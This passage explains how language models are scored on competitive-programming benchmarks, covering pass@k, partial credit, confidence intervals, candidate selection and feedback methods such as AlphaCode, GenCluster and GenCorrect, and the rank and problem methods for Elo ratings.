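Both GPT-OSS models solved more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but earned fewer points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but earned 5 percentage points more of the credit. This is probably partly because Gemini and Claude did better on the subtasks of problems they couldn't finish. The columns also weight the tasks differently, since the points are a share of each contest's total, so GPT-OSS-20B could solve 53% of the tasks and earn only 50% of the points.

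None of these figures is a first-attempt score. The first column, which Zou and colleagues call the pass rate, is a pass@8 because it counts the best of eight candidates.

Partial credit also changes what a model should submit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tells models in its instructions that a correct but slow program scoring 30% is better than a fast but broken one scoring 0%. Under the all-tests rule, both programs would score 0%.

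### Which problems, and which candidates

Even with a fixed definition, the score would have come out differently if the evaluators had chosen other problems or if the model had happened to write other programs. Drawing more candidates reduces only the second kind of error. If the problems are a random sample from a large pool, the variance of a pass@1 score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]}{N\,n}.$$

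The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from the luck of individual candidates. Only the second contains *n*.

Two imaginary models both have a true pass@1 of 50%. The *steady model* always solves the same half of the problems in the pool and never solves the rest. The *erratic model* has an even chance of solving each problem. Evaluators test both on 100 problems.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
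|---|---|---|
| Margin of error with one candidate per problem | ±10 points | ±10 points |
| Margin of error with ten candidates per problem | ±10 points | ±3 points |
| Typical change if the evaluators repeat the test on the same problems, one candidate each | none | several points |

The steady model would score the same every time on those 100 problems, but that score could still be 10 points away from its success rate on the whole pool.

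Real models fall somewhere between the two. Zou and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B on their benchmark with five differently worded prompts, and its pass rate stayed between 45.7% and 47.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The choice of 403 problems adds a standard error of about 2.5 points, more than three times that deviation. A team that reports only the spread across repeated runs on the same problems will therefore give too narrow a margin for new problems.

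### An interval for a published score

The best result on medium problems in Zheng and colleagues' June 2025 tests was o4-mini-high's 53.5%. The margin of error depends on the tier having 71 problems, which the published percentages support. The lowest nonzero score on the tier is 1.4%. If that represents one solved problem, the tier has between 69 and 74 problems, and only 71 can also produce the other published figures, such as 2.8%, 9.9% and 25.4%. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues report medium pass rates of 54.93% and 63.38%, which are 39 and 45 out of 71.

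So o4-mini-high solved 38 of 71 problems. The standard error of a proportion *p̂* from *N* problems, with one candidate each, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.535\times0.465}{71}}\approx 0.059.$$

The 95% interval, about 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from about 42% to 65%. The decimal in "53.5%" is useless for predicting how the model would do on other problems.

The interval accounts for chance, but not for a change in the kind of problem. In Nvidia's tests, o4-mini scored 22 points lower on medium problems from the second quarter of 2025 than on those from the first. With 60 problems in the first batch and 57 in the second, chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about 18 points, so the second batch was probably harder for the model.

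A comparison of two models on the same problems should count only the problems that one solved and the other didn't, because an easy set helps both. On the easy tier, o4-mini-high solved 59 of 71 problems and o3-mini solved 55. The evidence for o4-mini-high would be strongest if it solved everything that o3-mini did and four more. But if the models were equally good, four such differences would all favour the same model one time in eight. The evidence would be weaker still if o4-mini-high alone solved ten problems and o3-mini alone solved six. The easy tier alone can't establish which model is better, but on the medium tier o4-mini-high solved 38 problems and o3-mini solved 12.

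### What a score of zero proves

All 20 models scored 0% on the hard problems in the same tests. The standard error formula is no use here because it gives a margin of zero. It is better to calculate how high a model's true success rate could be before failing every problem would be surprising.

A model that can solve a share *p* of such problems will fail all *N* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

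$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Problems, none solved | Exact upper bound | 3/*N* |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 17 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| 71 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Wang and colleagues confirm that LiveCodeBench Pro has 13 hard problems from the second quarter of 2025. The model o4-mini solved none of them, but its success rate on problems of that kind could still be about 20%. GPT-5.2 solved three of the 13, which gives an exact 95% interval of 5% to 54% for its success rate.

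The bound for the June 2025 result is uncertain because a 0% score is possible with any number of problems, so we can't infer the size of the hard tier from it. If the hard tier had 71 problems, like the medium tier, the models' true pass rates were probably below about 4%. With only 13 problems, they could have been as high as about 20%.

Extra candidates per problem don't fix this, because the *N* in the bound has to be the number of problems. Suppose a model always solves one hard problem in ten and never solves the rest. There is about a 25% chance that a set of 13 contains none of the problems it can solve. In that case, ten candidates per problem would produce 130 failures, and using 130 as *N* would wrongly suggest that the model solves at most 2.3% of hard problems.

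### Whether the first attempt should decide

The main argument for first-attempt scores is that people often use models without a judge. A programmer who asks for code usually has no hidden tests to check it. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that can identify which of the *k* programs works, whereas a user of a code-completion tool should see just one suggestion.

A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one program per problem. With 100 programs per problem and the tests to pick a working one, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from generating extra programs depended on using the tests to choose among them.

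A single attempt without tools is too strict for comparing models with human contestants, though, because people can run their programs before they submit. Zheng and colleagues examined 125 rejected programs by o3-mini and 125 by humans, and found that 56 of the model's programs failed even the example tests, compared with 11 of the human ones. The model could not run its code, so some of its programs were rejected for mistakes that a contestant would normally have caught.

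Contestants may also resubmit after a rejection, and the penalty on Codeforces is modest. If a model's first program fails and its second passes, the model scores 0 on the problem under single-run pass@1, or 0.5 if pass@1 is averaged over both programs. A contestant who submitted the same two programs would keep most of the points.

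## Several attempts: candidates, submissions, feedback and tools

Evaluators give models extra chances to solve a problem in four ways.

| Procedure | Which programs reach the judge | What the model learns from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independent candidates (pass@k) | All *k*, and one success is enough | Nothing |
| Filtering | A few that software picks from many, without the hidden tests | Nothing, or only when to stop |
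| Resubmission | A program, then revised versions of it | The verdict, or the points for each subtask |
| Private testing | A program that the model has already run on its own tests | Nothing |

Many systems combine these methods. For example, OpenAI's o3 ran its own tests while it reasoned, and OpenAI then picked ten submissions from more than a thousand candidates.

### What pass@k rewards

The steady model and the erratic model from the previous section both have a pass@1 of 50%, but only the erratic model benefits from extra candidates. The steady model always solves the same half of the problems. The erratic model fails a problem only if all *k* candidates fail, which happens with probability 0.5ᵏ.

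| Candidates per problem | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% |

Unlike pass@1, pass@10 shows that the erratic model can solve every problem. But the 99.9% is misleading for someone who can't check the programs.

Pass@k also rewards guessing. Suppose a model can think of five plausible rules for a greedy problem, only one of which is right, and picks one at random on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. Zheng and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave o4-mini ten attempts per problem. The five topics that gained most included game theory, greedy methods and case work, where a contestant can often guess the right conclusion without proving it. The model still solved no problems in the hard tier.

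### Choosing a few submissions from many candidates

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced n@k for DeepMind's AlphaCode system. This measure is the share of problems solved when a system generates *k* candidates and submits at most *n* of them. Pass@k is the case where *n* equals *k*, so it is the upper limit for any method of choosing which candidates to submit.

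AlphaCode generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and submitted at most ten. It first discarded every program that failed the example tests, which removed about 99% of the candidates. A second model then generated new test inputs, and the system grouped the remaining programs that gave identical outputs on those inputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

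The ten candidates for Best Run show why the second step is useful. Six use the running total, three start at zero and one adds up all runs. All ten pass the example test, so the first step removes none. On the input −4, −2, −7, the programs that start at zero print 0 and the other seven print −2. A random pick from the larger group is correct six times in seven, compared with six in ten before grouping. The all-runs program stays in the larger group because a three-day input is too short to show that it is slow.

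AlphaCode solved 16.4% of its test problems when it chose ten submissions per problem from 1,000 candidates, and 29.6% when it chose them from 100,000.

Starting with the largest group works only if correct programs are common enough to form large groups. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) tested several selection methods on the 2025 IOI problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote 5,000 candidates for each subtask, and each method was allowed 50 submissions per problem. A gold medal required 438.3 out of 600 points.

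| Method of selection | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning first | 277 |
| Largest groups first | 300 |
| Random | 300 |
| Tournament between groups | 447 |

In the tournament, part of a method called GenCluster, the model compared programs from two groups at a time and chose the better one. Each group had ten of these comparisons, against randomly chosen groups, and the groups with the most wins went first. Picking from the largest groups was no better than chance, probably because most programs for such hard problems are wrong and many share the same mistake.

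A year earlier, the gap between the solutions a model could write and those a system could pick out was even wider. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a report by OpenAI, describes o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model trained further in programming, which competed at the 2024 IOI. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask and grouped them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs. It ranked the groups partly by a learned scoring function and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

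OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which put it at the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The candidates included enough good programs for a gold medal, but the method for selecting 50 of them gained only 57 of the 206 points between random choice and 10,000 submissions. The 362 should not be quoted as a contest result, because human contestants were limited to 50 submissions per problem.

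OpenAI then tested o3 on the same problems. The model wrote 1,024 candidates per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64. A similar rule, submitting the candidates with the longest reasoning first, did worse than choosing at random for GPT-OSS-120B, so a selection method that suits one model may not suit another.

The same report gives o3's results on each of 102 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, with 1,162 candidates per problem. With these results totalled, we can measure the benefit of generating more candidates separately from the benefit of selecting better among them.

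| Programs that the judge tests | Problems solved out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random candidate | 46 on average |
| Ten random candidates | 62 on average |
| The top-ranked candidate | 62 |
| The ten top-ranked candidates | 73 |
| All 1,162 candidates | 79 |

One program chosen by OpenAI's learned ranking solved as many problems as ten chosen at random. On a problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 candidates were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the ranking put a correct program first. A score based on ten submissions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates they came from.

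### Testing a program before submission

To look for mistakes that the example tests miss, a model with a terminal can write a second program that is slow but almost certainly correct, and compare its output with that of the original solution on random inputs. Programmers call this stress testing.

The all-runs program is an ideal reference for Best Run. Suppose the model's draft starts at zero, and the model compares it with the all-runs program on random three-day inputs, with each day equally likely to bring a profit or a loss. The two programs disagree when all three days bring a loss, which happens in one input out of eight, so a hundred inputs would almost certainly expose the mistake. Inputs of 20 days would be much less useful, because only about one in a million contains only losses. In an example from OpenAI's report, o3 follows the same principle, comparing a fast program with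 a slow one on random strings of one to four letters.

Small experiments can also help a model find an algorithm. For example, computing a game's answers for every small board may show that they repeat in a cycle.

The measured benefit of tools varies. When Yang, Liu and colleagues gave Nemotron-Cascade 2 tools to use while it reasoned, its score on medium LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the second quarter of 2025 rose from 27.6% to 36.8%, about five more problems out of 57. On easy problems it rose only from 87.0% to 89.3%. The CP-Agent system, described in the previous section, nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat's first-submission score, but it also supplied lessons saved from older problems, so testing may not explain the whole gain.

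### Do tools explain o4-mini's rating?

OpenAI (2025) advertised "full tool access" when it released o4-mini in April 2025. Zheng and colleagues say that OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for the model with a terminal and several attempts per problem, and they tried to work out how much of that rating came from the extra attempts.

Zheng and colleagues ran o4-mini on LiveCodeBench Pro at its medium reasoning setting, without tools. Allowing ten attempts per problem instead of one raised its rating by 541 points, from 1793 to 2334. That was still 385 points below OpenAI's figure, and they conjecture that tools account for most of the remaining gap.

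Their best evidence is that o4-mini-high, the same model at its high reasoning setting, produced unusually many programs that did not compile. They suggest that it learned to rely on a compiler during training. If so, testing it without a compiler would hurt its results more than those of a model trained without one.

But OpenAI's test may have differed in other ways that could each explain much of the gap:

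- **Reasoning setting.** With one attempt and no tools, o4-mini-high reached 2116, which is 323 points above the medium setting. If OpenAI used the high setting, more reasoning could account for much of the difference.
- **Selection.** Zheng and colleagues drew ten candidates and submitted them all. For o3, OpenAI chose ten from 1,162. If it tested o4-mini the same way, part of the gap comes from the ranking. Selection was worth 407 points to o1-ioi, whose Codeforces rating rose from 1807 to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the example tests, and to 2214 with the full selection method.
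- **Problems and scoring.** The two ratings came from different sets of contests, and the method of turning results into a rating can itself add points.

Tools probably helped, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. A direct test would run o4-mini twice on the same problems, with the same reasoning setting and ten submissions each time, but with terminal access in only one run. OpenAI has since removed o4-mini from ChatGPT and marked it as deprecated for developers, so there may not be much time left to run this test.

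### GenCorrect: using the judge's feedback

With resubmission, the judge's response can shape the next program. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, built a method called GenCorrect around this idea at Nvidia. For an IOI problem, it repeats the following round five times:

1. **Generate.** The model writes up to 200 candidates, and the prompt tells it to concentrate on one subtask. In the first round it sees only the problem.
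2. **Filter.** The system compiles the candidates and discards those that fail to compile or look incomplete.
3. **Diversify.** The system picks one candidate as a starting point, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose text is least similar to those it has already picked, until it has ten. It assigns every other candidate to the most similar of the ten.
4. **Submit.** From each of the ten groups, the system submits the program that looks most complete, based on features such as its length and whether it reads input and returns a value. The judge returns a score for each subtask.
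5. **Update.** The system records the best score so far on each subtask. It passes these scores to the next round, together with the round's best program and three others chosen to fill the remaining gaps.

The scores recorded in the fifth step never decrease, because each subtask keeps its highest score from any round.

Suppose Best Run has a 30-point subtask for at most 1,000 days and a 70-point subtask for the full limits. If the best program in the first round adds up all runs, it scores 30 out of 30 on the first subtask and 0 out of 70 on the second. The next prompt includes the program and these scores, with instructions to work on a subtask that is still unsolved. The model may also discard the old programs and start again, which it needs to do here because no small repair will make the all-runs program fast enough.

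Ficek and colleagues tested two models. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, while Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. These are their average scores at the 2025 IOI, where the gold threshold was 438.3.

| Condition | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate per problem | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect after one round, 10 submissions | 360.6 | 343.9 |
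| GenCorrect after five rounds, 50 submissions | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| 200 independent candidates, all judged | 461 | 505 |

Nano-CC gained 177 points in all, about 70 of them in the first round, before the model had received any feedback. The other 108 came in the next four rounds, but those rounds also added up to 800 candidates and 40 submissions, so feedback may not explain all of that gain. To isolate its effect, evaluators would need a run with the same number of candidates and submissions, but without showing the model the scores.

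The last row of the table is the nearest substitute. GenCorrect did about as well with 50 submissions as the same models did when the judge scored 200 independent candidates, but it generated up to five times as many candidates. That is worthwhile in a contest, where the rules limit submissions but not candidates. An adapted version of the system, based on Ultra-CC, later outscored every human contestant at the 2026 IOI.

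GenCorrect helped less on the 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Over successive rounds, the number of problems solved rose from 8.6 to 9.4 for Nano-CC and from 9.0 to 9.6 for Ultra-CC. Ficek and colleagues suggest that an acceptance or rejection alone gives the model less information than a list of subtask scores. Both models also had less room to improve, because they had solved more than 70% of the problems in the first round.

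### When feedback doesn't help

Refine@K measures success after feedback. According to Wang and colleagues, it comes from the benchmark ICPC-Eval and gives the model up to *K* turns per problem. On each turn after the first, the model sees its previous answer and the result of running it. The problem counts as solved if any of the *K* programs is correct. Pass@K allows the same number of programs, but the model starts afresh each time.

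Feedback seems as if it should make Refine@K the higher score, but on the interactive problems of InteractBench it was lower.

| Model | Pass@5 | Refine@5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 51.3% | 49.1% |

Li and colleagues, who built InteractBench, found that models could use feedback to fix some errors in execution, but many of the remaining failures came from the reasoning that the problem required. A model that sees its old program may keep patching a bad idea when a fresh attempt might start with a good one. GenCorrect reduces this risk by generating many new candidates in each round and showing the model several different programs.

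*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested a method that combines longer reasoning, several candidates and several rounds. On problems from the 2025 IOI, the method worked better with a human judge than with a language model as the judge. A language model's assessment of a program is therefore a poor replacement for reliable feedback, at least on problems this hard.

### What a rejected submission costs

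Pass@k gives the same credit whether the first or the tenth program succeeds. Contests differ in how much they charge for the nine failures.

| Contest | Cost of nine rejections before a success |
|---|---|
| IOI | No points, but nine of the 50 permitted submissions |
| ICPC | 180 minutes of penalty time |
| Codeforces, 1,000-point problem solved after ten minutes of a two-hour round | 450 points, leaving 510 instead of 960 |

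The ICPC penalty only breaks ties, so solving a problem with three hours of penalty is better than leaving it unsolved. On Codeforces, a solved problem always earns at least 30% of its initial score, so further attempts can still raise a contestant's score. AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of contestants with at most ten submissions per problem. Without that limit, it used an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem and reached the top 48.8%, even after penalties.

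Stronger models need fewer retries. In the Codeforces test described above, o3 solved 62 of its 73 problems on the first submission, so penalties would have made little difference to most of its results.

### What a fair report contains

A score from several attempts needs a description of the whole procedure. Ultra-CC's 502 points at the 2025 IOI could be reported like this:

| Item | Ultra-CC with GenCorrect |
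|---|---|
| Score with one candidate per problem | 304 |
| Candidates per problem | Up to 1,000 |
| Submissions per problem | 50 |
| Method of selection | Varied program text and signs of a complete program |
| Feedback | Subtask scores after every ten submissions |
| Tools | A compiler, which the system ran |
| Computation per problem | Roughly 90 million tokens |
| Number of runs | Five |

The token figure is an estimate based on the roughly 90,000 tokens per candidate that Ultra-CC generated in single-attempt tests and the maximum of 1,000 candidates that GenCorrect generates. For comparison, GenCluster used about 14.6 billion tokens on the six problems of the same olympiad, or about 2.4 billion per problem. Half of these tokens were used for the tournament.

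Reports of results should state how much computation each system used, because systems with the same submission limit can use very different amounts. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 343.37 at the 2025 IOI with at most 1,000 candidates and 50 submissions per problem. GenCluster also made 50 submissions per problem but chose them from 5,000 candidates for each of 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in all.

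Token counts alone aren't enough to compare models of different sizes. Ultra-CC uses about 18 times as many parameters per token as Nano-CC, so one attempt by Ultra-CC takes roughly as much computation as 18 attempts of the same length by Nano-CC. Ultra-CC leads by 13 points when each model gets one attempt, but Nano-CC would probably score higher if both had the same computing budget and the judge scored every candidate.

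## Elo ratings: turning solved problems into a number comparable with humans

A pass rate depends on which problems the evaluators chose, and it has no human equivalent unless people attempted the same problems. Elo ratings address both difficulties by placing models on the scale that Codeforces uses for its contestants. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A does better is

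$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two ratings. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance, and a lead of 800 gives about 99%.

In November 2024, Quan and colleagues collected the ratings of Codeforces users. The median was 1073, the 90th percentile was 1603 and the 99th was 2157. The top 1% ranged from 2157 to 4009, so "better than 99% of humans" covers people of very different strength. Someone rated 2157 would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of beating someone rated 4009.

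Evaluators calculate a model's rating in two ways. The *rank method* is based on the place the model would have taken in a contest, while the *problem method* is based only on which rated problems it solved.

### The rank method

CodeElo, Quan and colleagues' benchmark, uses the rank method. The model attempts every problem in a past contest, and the evaluators score its submissions by the contest's rules. They then work out its place, *m*, among the *n* people who took part, and look for the rating *r* that satisfies

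$$m=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(r-R_i)/400}}.$$

Each term is the chance that one contestant, rated $R_i$, beats the model, so the sum is the expected number of contestants who finish ahead of it. The sum always falls as *r* rises, so a computer can find *r* by trying a value and adjusting it up or down.

Suppose a model comes 100th in a contest with 500 people rated 1200, 400 rated 1600 and 100 rated 2000.

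| Trial rating | Expected ahead, from the 1200s | From the 1600s | From the 2000s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 45 | 200 | 91 | 336 |
| 2000 | 5 | 36 | 50 | 91 |
| 1977 | 6 | 41 | 53 | 100 |

The model's rating for this contest is 1977.

The equation is slightly off, because a model in 100th place has 99 people ahead of it, not 100. The error hardly matters in the middle of the standings, and at the top it helps by giving a winner a finite rating. The correct count of zero people ahead would imply an infinite one. The sum is always less than *n*, so a model that finishes last has no finite rating, and the evaluators' software has to set a minimum. Quan and colleagues list ratings of exactly 0 for many weak models in the harder divisions, which looks like such a minimum.

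A single contest gives only a rough estimate of a model's Elo rating. For most models, Quan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points across contests. They explain that weak models solve so few problems that solving one more changes their ranking a great deal. Averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points.

Codeforces instead updates a person's rating after every contest. In Quan and colleagues' simplified account, the rating moves halfway from its old value towards the latest result. Such a rating varies less than a single contest result, although they conclude that it varies just as much. If one result has variance *v*, the rating's variance *V* settles where *V* = *V*/4 + *v*/4, so *V* is a third of *v*. An average over 54 contests is still far steadier.

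### The problem method

LiveCodeBench Pro ignores the standings. Zheng and colleagues treat each problem as an opponent with its own rating, $d_i$. A model rated *r* solves it with probability

$$\pi_i(r)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(d_i-r)/400}}.$$

The model's rating is the value of *r* that best explains its results. The logarithm of the probability of the whole set of results is

$$L(r)=\sum_{\text{solved}}\ln\pi_i(r)+\sum_{\text{failed}}\ln(1-\pi_i(r)).$$

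If the model solved *s* problems, the slope of this curve is

$$L'(r)=\frac{\ln 10}{400}\left(s-\sum_{\text{all}}\pi_i(r)\right).$$

The slope is zero at the peak, so the best rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number.

Take three problems, rated 2000, 2400 and 2800, and a model that solves two of them.

| Trial rating | Chance on 2000 | Chance on 2400 | Chance on 2800 | Expected number solved |
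|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1.50 |
| 2600 | 97% | 76% | 24% | 1.97 |
| 2614 | 97% | 77% | 26% | 2.00 |
| 2800 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 2.40 |

The estimate is about 2610. If the model solves all three problems, there is no estimate. The expected number solved approaches three as the rating rises but never reaches it, so a higher rating always fits the results better. There is also no estimate for a model that solves none, because a lower rating always fits better.

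Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a *prior*, an assumption about the model's rating before the test. Their prior is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. They subtract $(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ from $L(r)$, which pulls the estimate towards *μ*. They don't give their values for *μ* and *σ*, so the two priors in this table, both with a mean of 1500, are only illustrations.

| Problems solved | No prior | Prior with *σ* = 350 | Prior with *σ* = 700 |
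|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2190 | 1900 | 2090 |
| Two | 2610 | 2190 | 2470 |
| Three | no finite rating | 2460 | 2860 |

When a rating is based on three problems, the choice of prior can move it by 400 points. With several hundred problems, the choice matters little unless the model solves nearly all of them or almost none. The prior has more effect on ratings by topic, because a topic in LiveCodeBench Pro may have only about 20 problems.

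Chance also adds error. If every problem had the same rating as the model, which is the most informative case, the standard error from *N* problems would be about $347/\sqrt{N}$ points, or 74 points for the 22 two-pointers problems and 35 for a set of 100. Real errors are larger because problems that are far too easy or too hard for the model add very little information. In the three-problem example, the standard error is about 280 points.

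### Do harder solves count for more?

Zheng and colleagues write that a model that solves many easy problems gets a lower rating than one that solves fewer but harder problems, even if their pass rates are equal. This can be true if the models are tested on different problems, but it is false if they are tested on the same ones.

Suppose model A solves the problems rated 2000 and 2400, and model B solves those rated 2400 and 2800. Both get a rating of 2610. The equation for the most likely rating includes the number of problems solved but not which ones, and adding a prior doesn't change this.

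The result seems fair to B because, under the Elo formula, failing the problem rated 2000 counts against B exactly as much as solving the one rated 2800 counts in its favour. At any rating, A's results are 100 times as likely as B's. Results like B's are therefore better evidence that human ratings don't describe the model well than that it is stronger than A.

Problem difficulty affects the comparison between models when they are tested on different sets of problems. A model that solves two of three problems rated 1600, 2000 and 2400 gets a rating of about 2210, which is 400 points lower than that of a model that solves two of three rated 2000, 2400 and 2800. The method can therefore correct for differences in difficulty when comparing results on segment-tree and two-pointers problems. If each model is tested once on the same problems, the method ranks them in the same order as their pass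 rates.

Quan and colleagues make a similar claim for the rank method, and for that method it holds in standard Codeforces rounds, which give more points for harder problems. In one Division 2 round, Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved the first two problems and the last, but none of the three in between. It earned 2,825 of its 4,061 points on the last problem and placed 20th among 11,032 contestants, according to Yang, Liu and colleagues. In Division 3 and educational rounds, every problem counts the same, so solving a harder one earns nothing extra.

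### Penalties and typing speed

Under the rank method, a model's score also depends on the order of its submissions. Evaluators often have to make up this order because they generate several candidates at once.

Best Run, the example problem about a shop's profits, shows the range of possible scores. Suppose it is worth 1,000 points, each rejection before the first success deducts 50, and the judge would accept six of a model's ten candidates.

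| Order of submission | Rejections before the first success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program first | 0 | 1,000 |
| Average over all orders | 0.57 | 971 |
| All wrong programs first | 4 | 800 |

The middle row uses a formula from *Nemotron-Cascade*. If *k* of *N* candidates are correct, the expected number of rejections is (*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1). The *k* correct programs divide the sequence into *k* + 1 stretches, and each wrong program is equally likely to fall in any of them. Only the wrong programs in the first stretch incur a penalty. This average is the most sensible choice for candidates that a model wrote independently, since neither extreme describes what would usually happen.

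Time is a larger advantage for the models. Quan and colleagues assume a model submits within the first minute and deduct nothing for time. A person who solves a 1,000-point problem an hour into a two-hour round loses 240 points, more than the model would lose for four rejections. The model therefore finishes ahead of most people who solved the same problems. Zheng and colleagues estimate that this assumption of "infinite typing speed" adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating.

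The speed bonus makes the rating a poor measure of reasoning, since a model can gain it without solving anything that its human rivals couldn't. The bonus is still arguably deserved, because speed is part of a contest and models are fast. At 100 tokens per second, o4-mini-high would take four minutes to generate the 24,000 tokens it used on an average problem, and would lose 16 points out of 1,000.

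The problem method has no time penalty, but a model that attempts each problem separately still benefits when a problem's rating is high partly because contestants ran out of time.

### When Elo Lies

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind LiveCodeBench Pro, measured how far such choices can move a rating. They used the rank method and built a benchmark of 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, with 260 problems and 13,691 tests. A language model generated most of the tests. The five models were DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each of the three experiments used eight of the contests, two from each division.

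| What changed | Largest shift | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of submissions, from successes first to failures first | 394 points in one contest | Qwen3 235B |
| Division, from Division 2 to Division 4 | 1,122 points between averages | DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Repeated runs on the same eight contests | 349 points between averages | MiniMax-M2 |

These are the largest shifts, and typical ones can be much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, changing the order moved the rating by an average of 17 points with three candidates per problem and 70 points with nine. With more candidates, more failures can come before the first success.

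The 1,122-point gap is the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek averaged 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, where the problems are easiest. It is strange that a model so strong in the harder division fell below the median user among beginners. *When Elo Lies* didn't use the official judge. Its verdicts came from generated tests and, for problems with several valid answers, from checkers written by DeepSeek-R1. A faulty checker that rejected correct programs could explain the low rating, and with two contests per division, one bad contest would have a large effect on the average.

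The results from repeated runs are easier to believe. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832, 1503 and 1483 in its first three runs. Kimi K2 was much steadier, staying between 1919 and 1948. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings differed by 1348 points, enough to move an average over eight contests by nearly 170 points.

In the best-known example in *When Elo Lies*, DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for DeepSeek-R1 and later gave 1,530 for the same version. By the Elo formula, someone rated 2,029 would beat someone rated 1,530 about 95% of the time. *When Elo Lies* doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, but its experiments suggest that a different choice of contests could be enough. LiveCodeBench Pro, which used the problem method and one attempt, gave the model 1,442.

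Zheng, Dong and colleagues recommend that evaluators fix the contests and the order of submissions, run each model several times and report all of these settings. They call direct comparisons without such standards "meaningless". That is too strong for differences of a thousand points between models tested under similar conditions, but it is a fair warning about differences of one or two hundred.

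### Strong models in weak rounds

Nvidia's two Nemotron-Cascade reports list a model's place and rating in every contest, so readers can see where the swings in rating come from. Both use the rank method with eight attempts per problem and the average penalty described above.

The 14-billion-parameter model in the first report reached a rating of 2631 in one open round but only 938 in a Division 1 round, where it solved nothing. Nemotron-Cascade 2 came fourth of 11,206 in the same open round, for a rating of 3830. When the researchers let it run Python, it missed one problem it had solved without Python, came 55th and got 3008. Python raised its overall average slightly, so the drop was probably bad luck.

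The ratings also have a ceiling that depends on the round.

| Round | Model | Place | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 4 | Nemotron-Cascade-14B | 1st of 28,033 | 1522 |
| Division 3 | Nemotron-Cascade-14B | 1st of 24,140 | 1699 |
| Division 2 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 1st of 18,823 | 2198 |
| Open to all | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 4th of 11,206 | 3830 |

The equation alone can't explain the first row. Even if all 28,033 contestants had been rated 0, it would have given the winner about 1780. The software probably stops its search at the highest human rating in the round. That would also explain why, in one Division 2 round, two Nvidia models both got 2018 although one came fourth and the other 339th.

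Including a weak round can therefore lower a strong model's average rating, even if the model wins that round. The first report averaged ratings over 51 rounds. The second dropped the 11 rounds in Divisions 3 and 4, leaving 40, and the models that appear in both reports had higher ratings in the second.

| Model | 51 rounds | 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 2169 | 2266 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 1979 | 2119 |
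| Nemotron-Cascade-14B | 1932 | 2004 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 1800 | 1894 |

The contest-by-contest results for Nemotron-Cascade-14B confirm the explanation. The model averaged 1673 in the 11 rounds. Removing them from its record gives 2003, which matches the new figure within rounding, so the higher rating does not reflect any improvement in the model.

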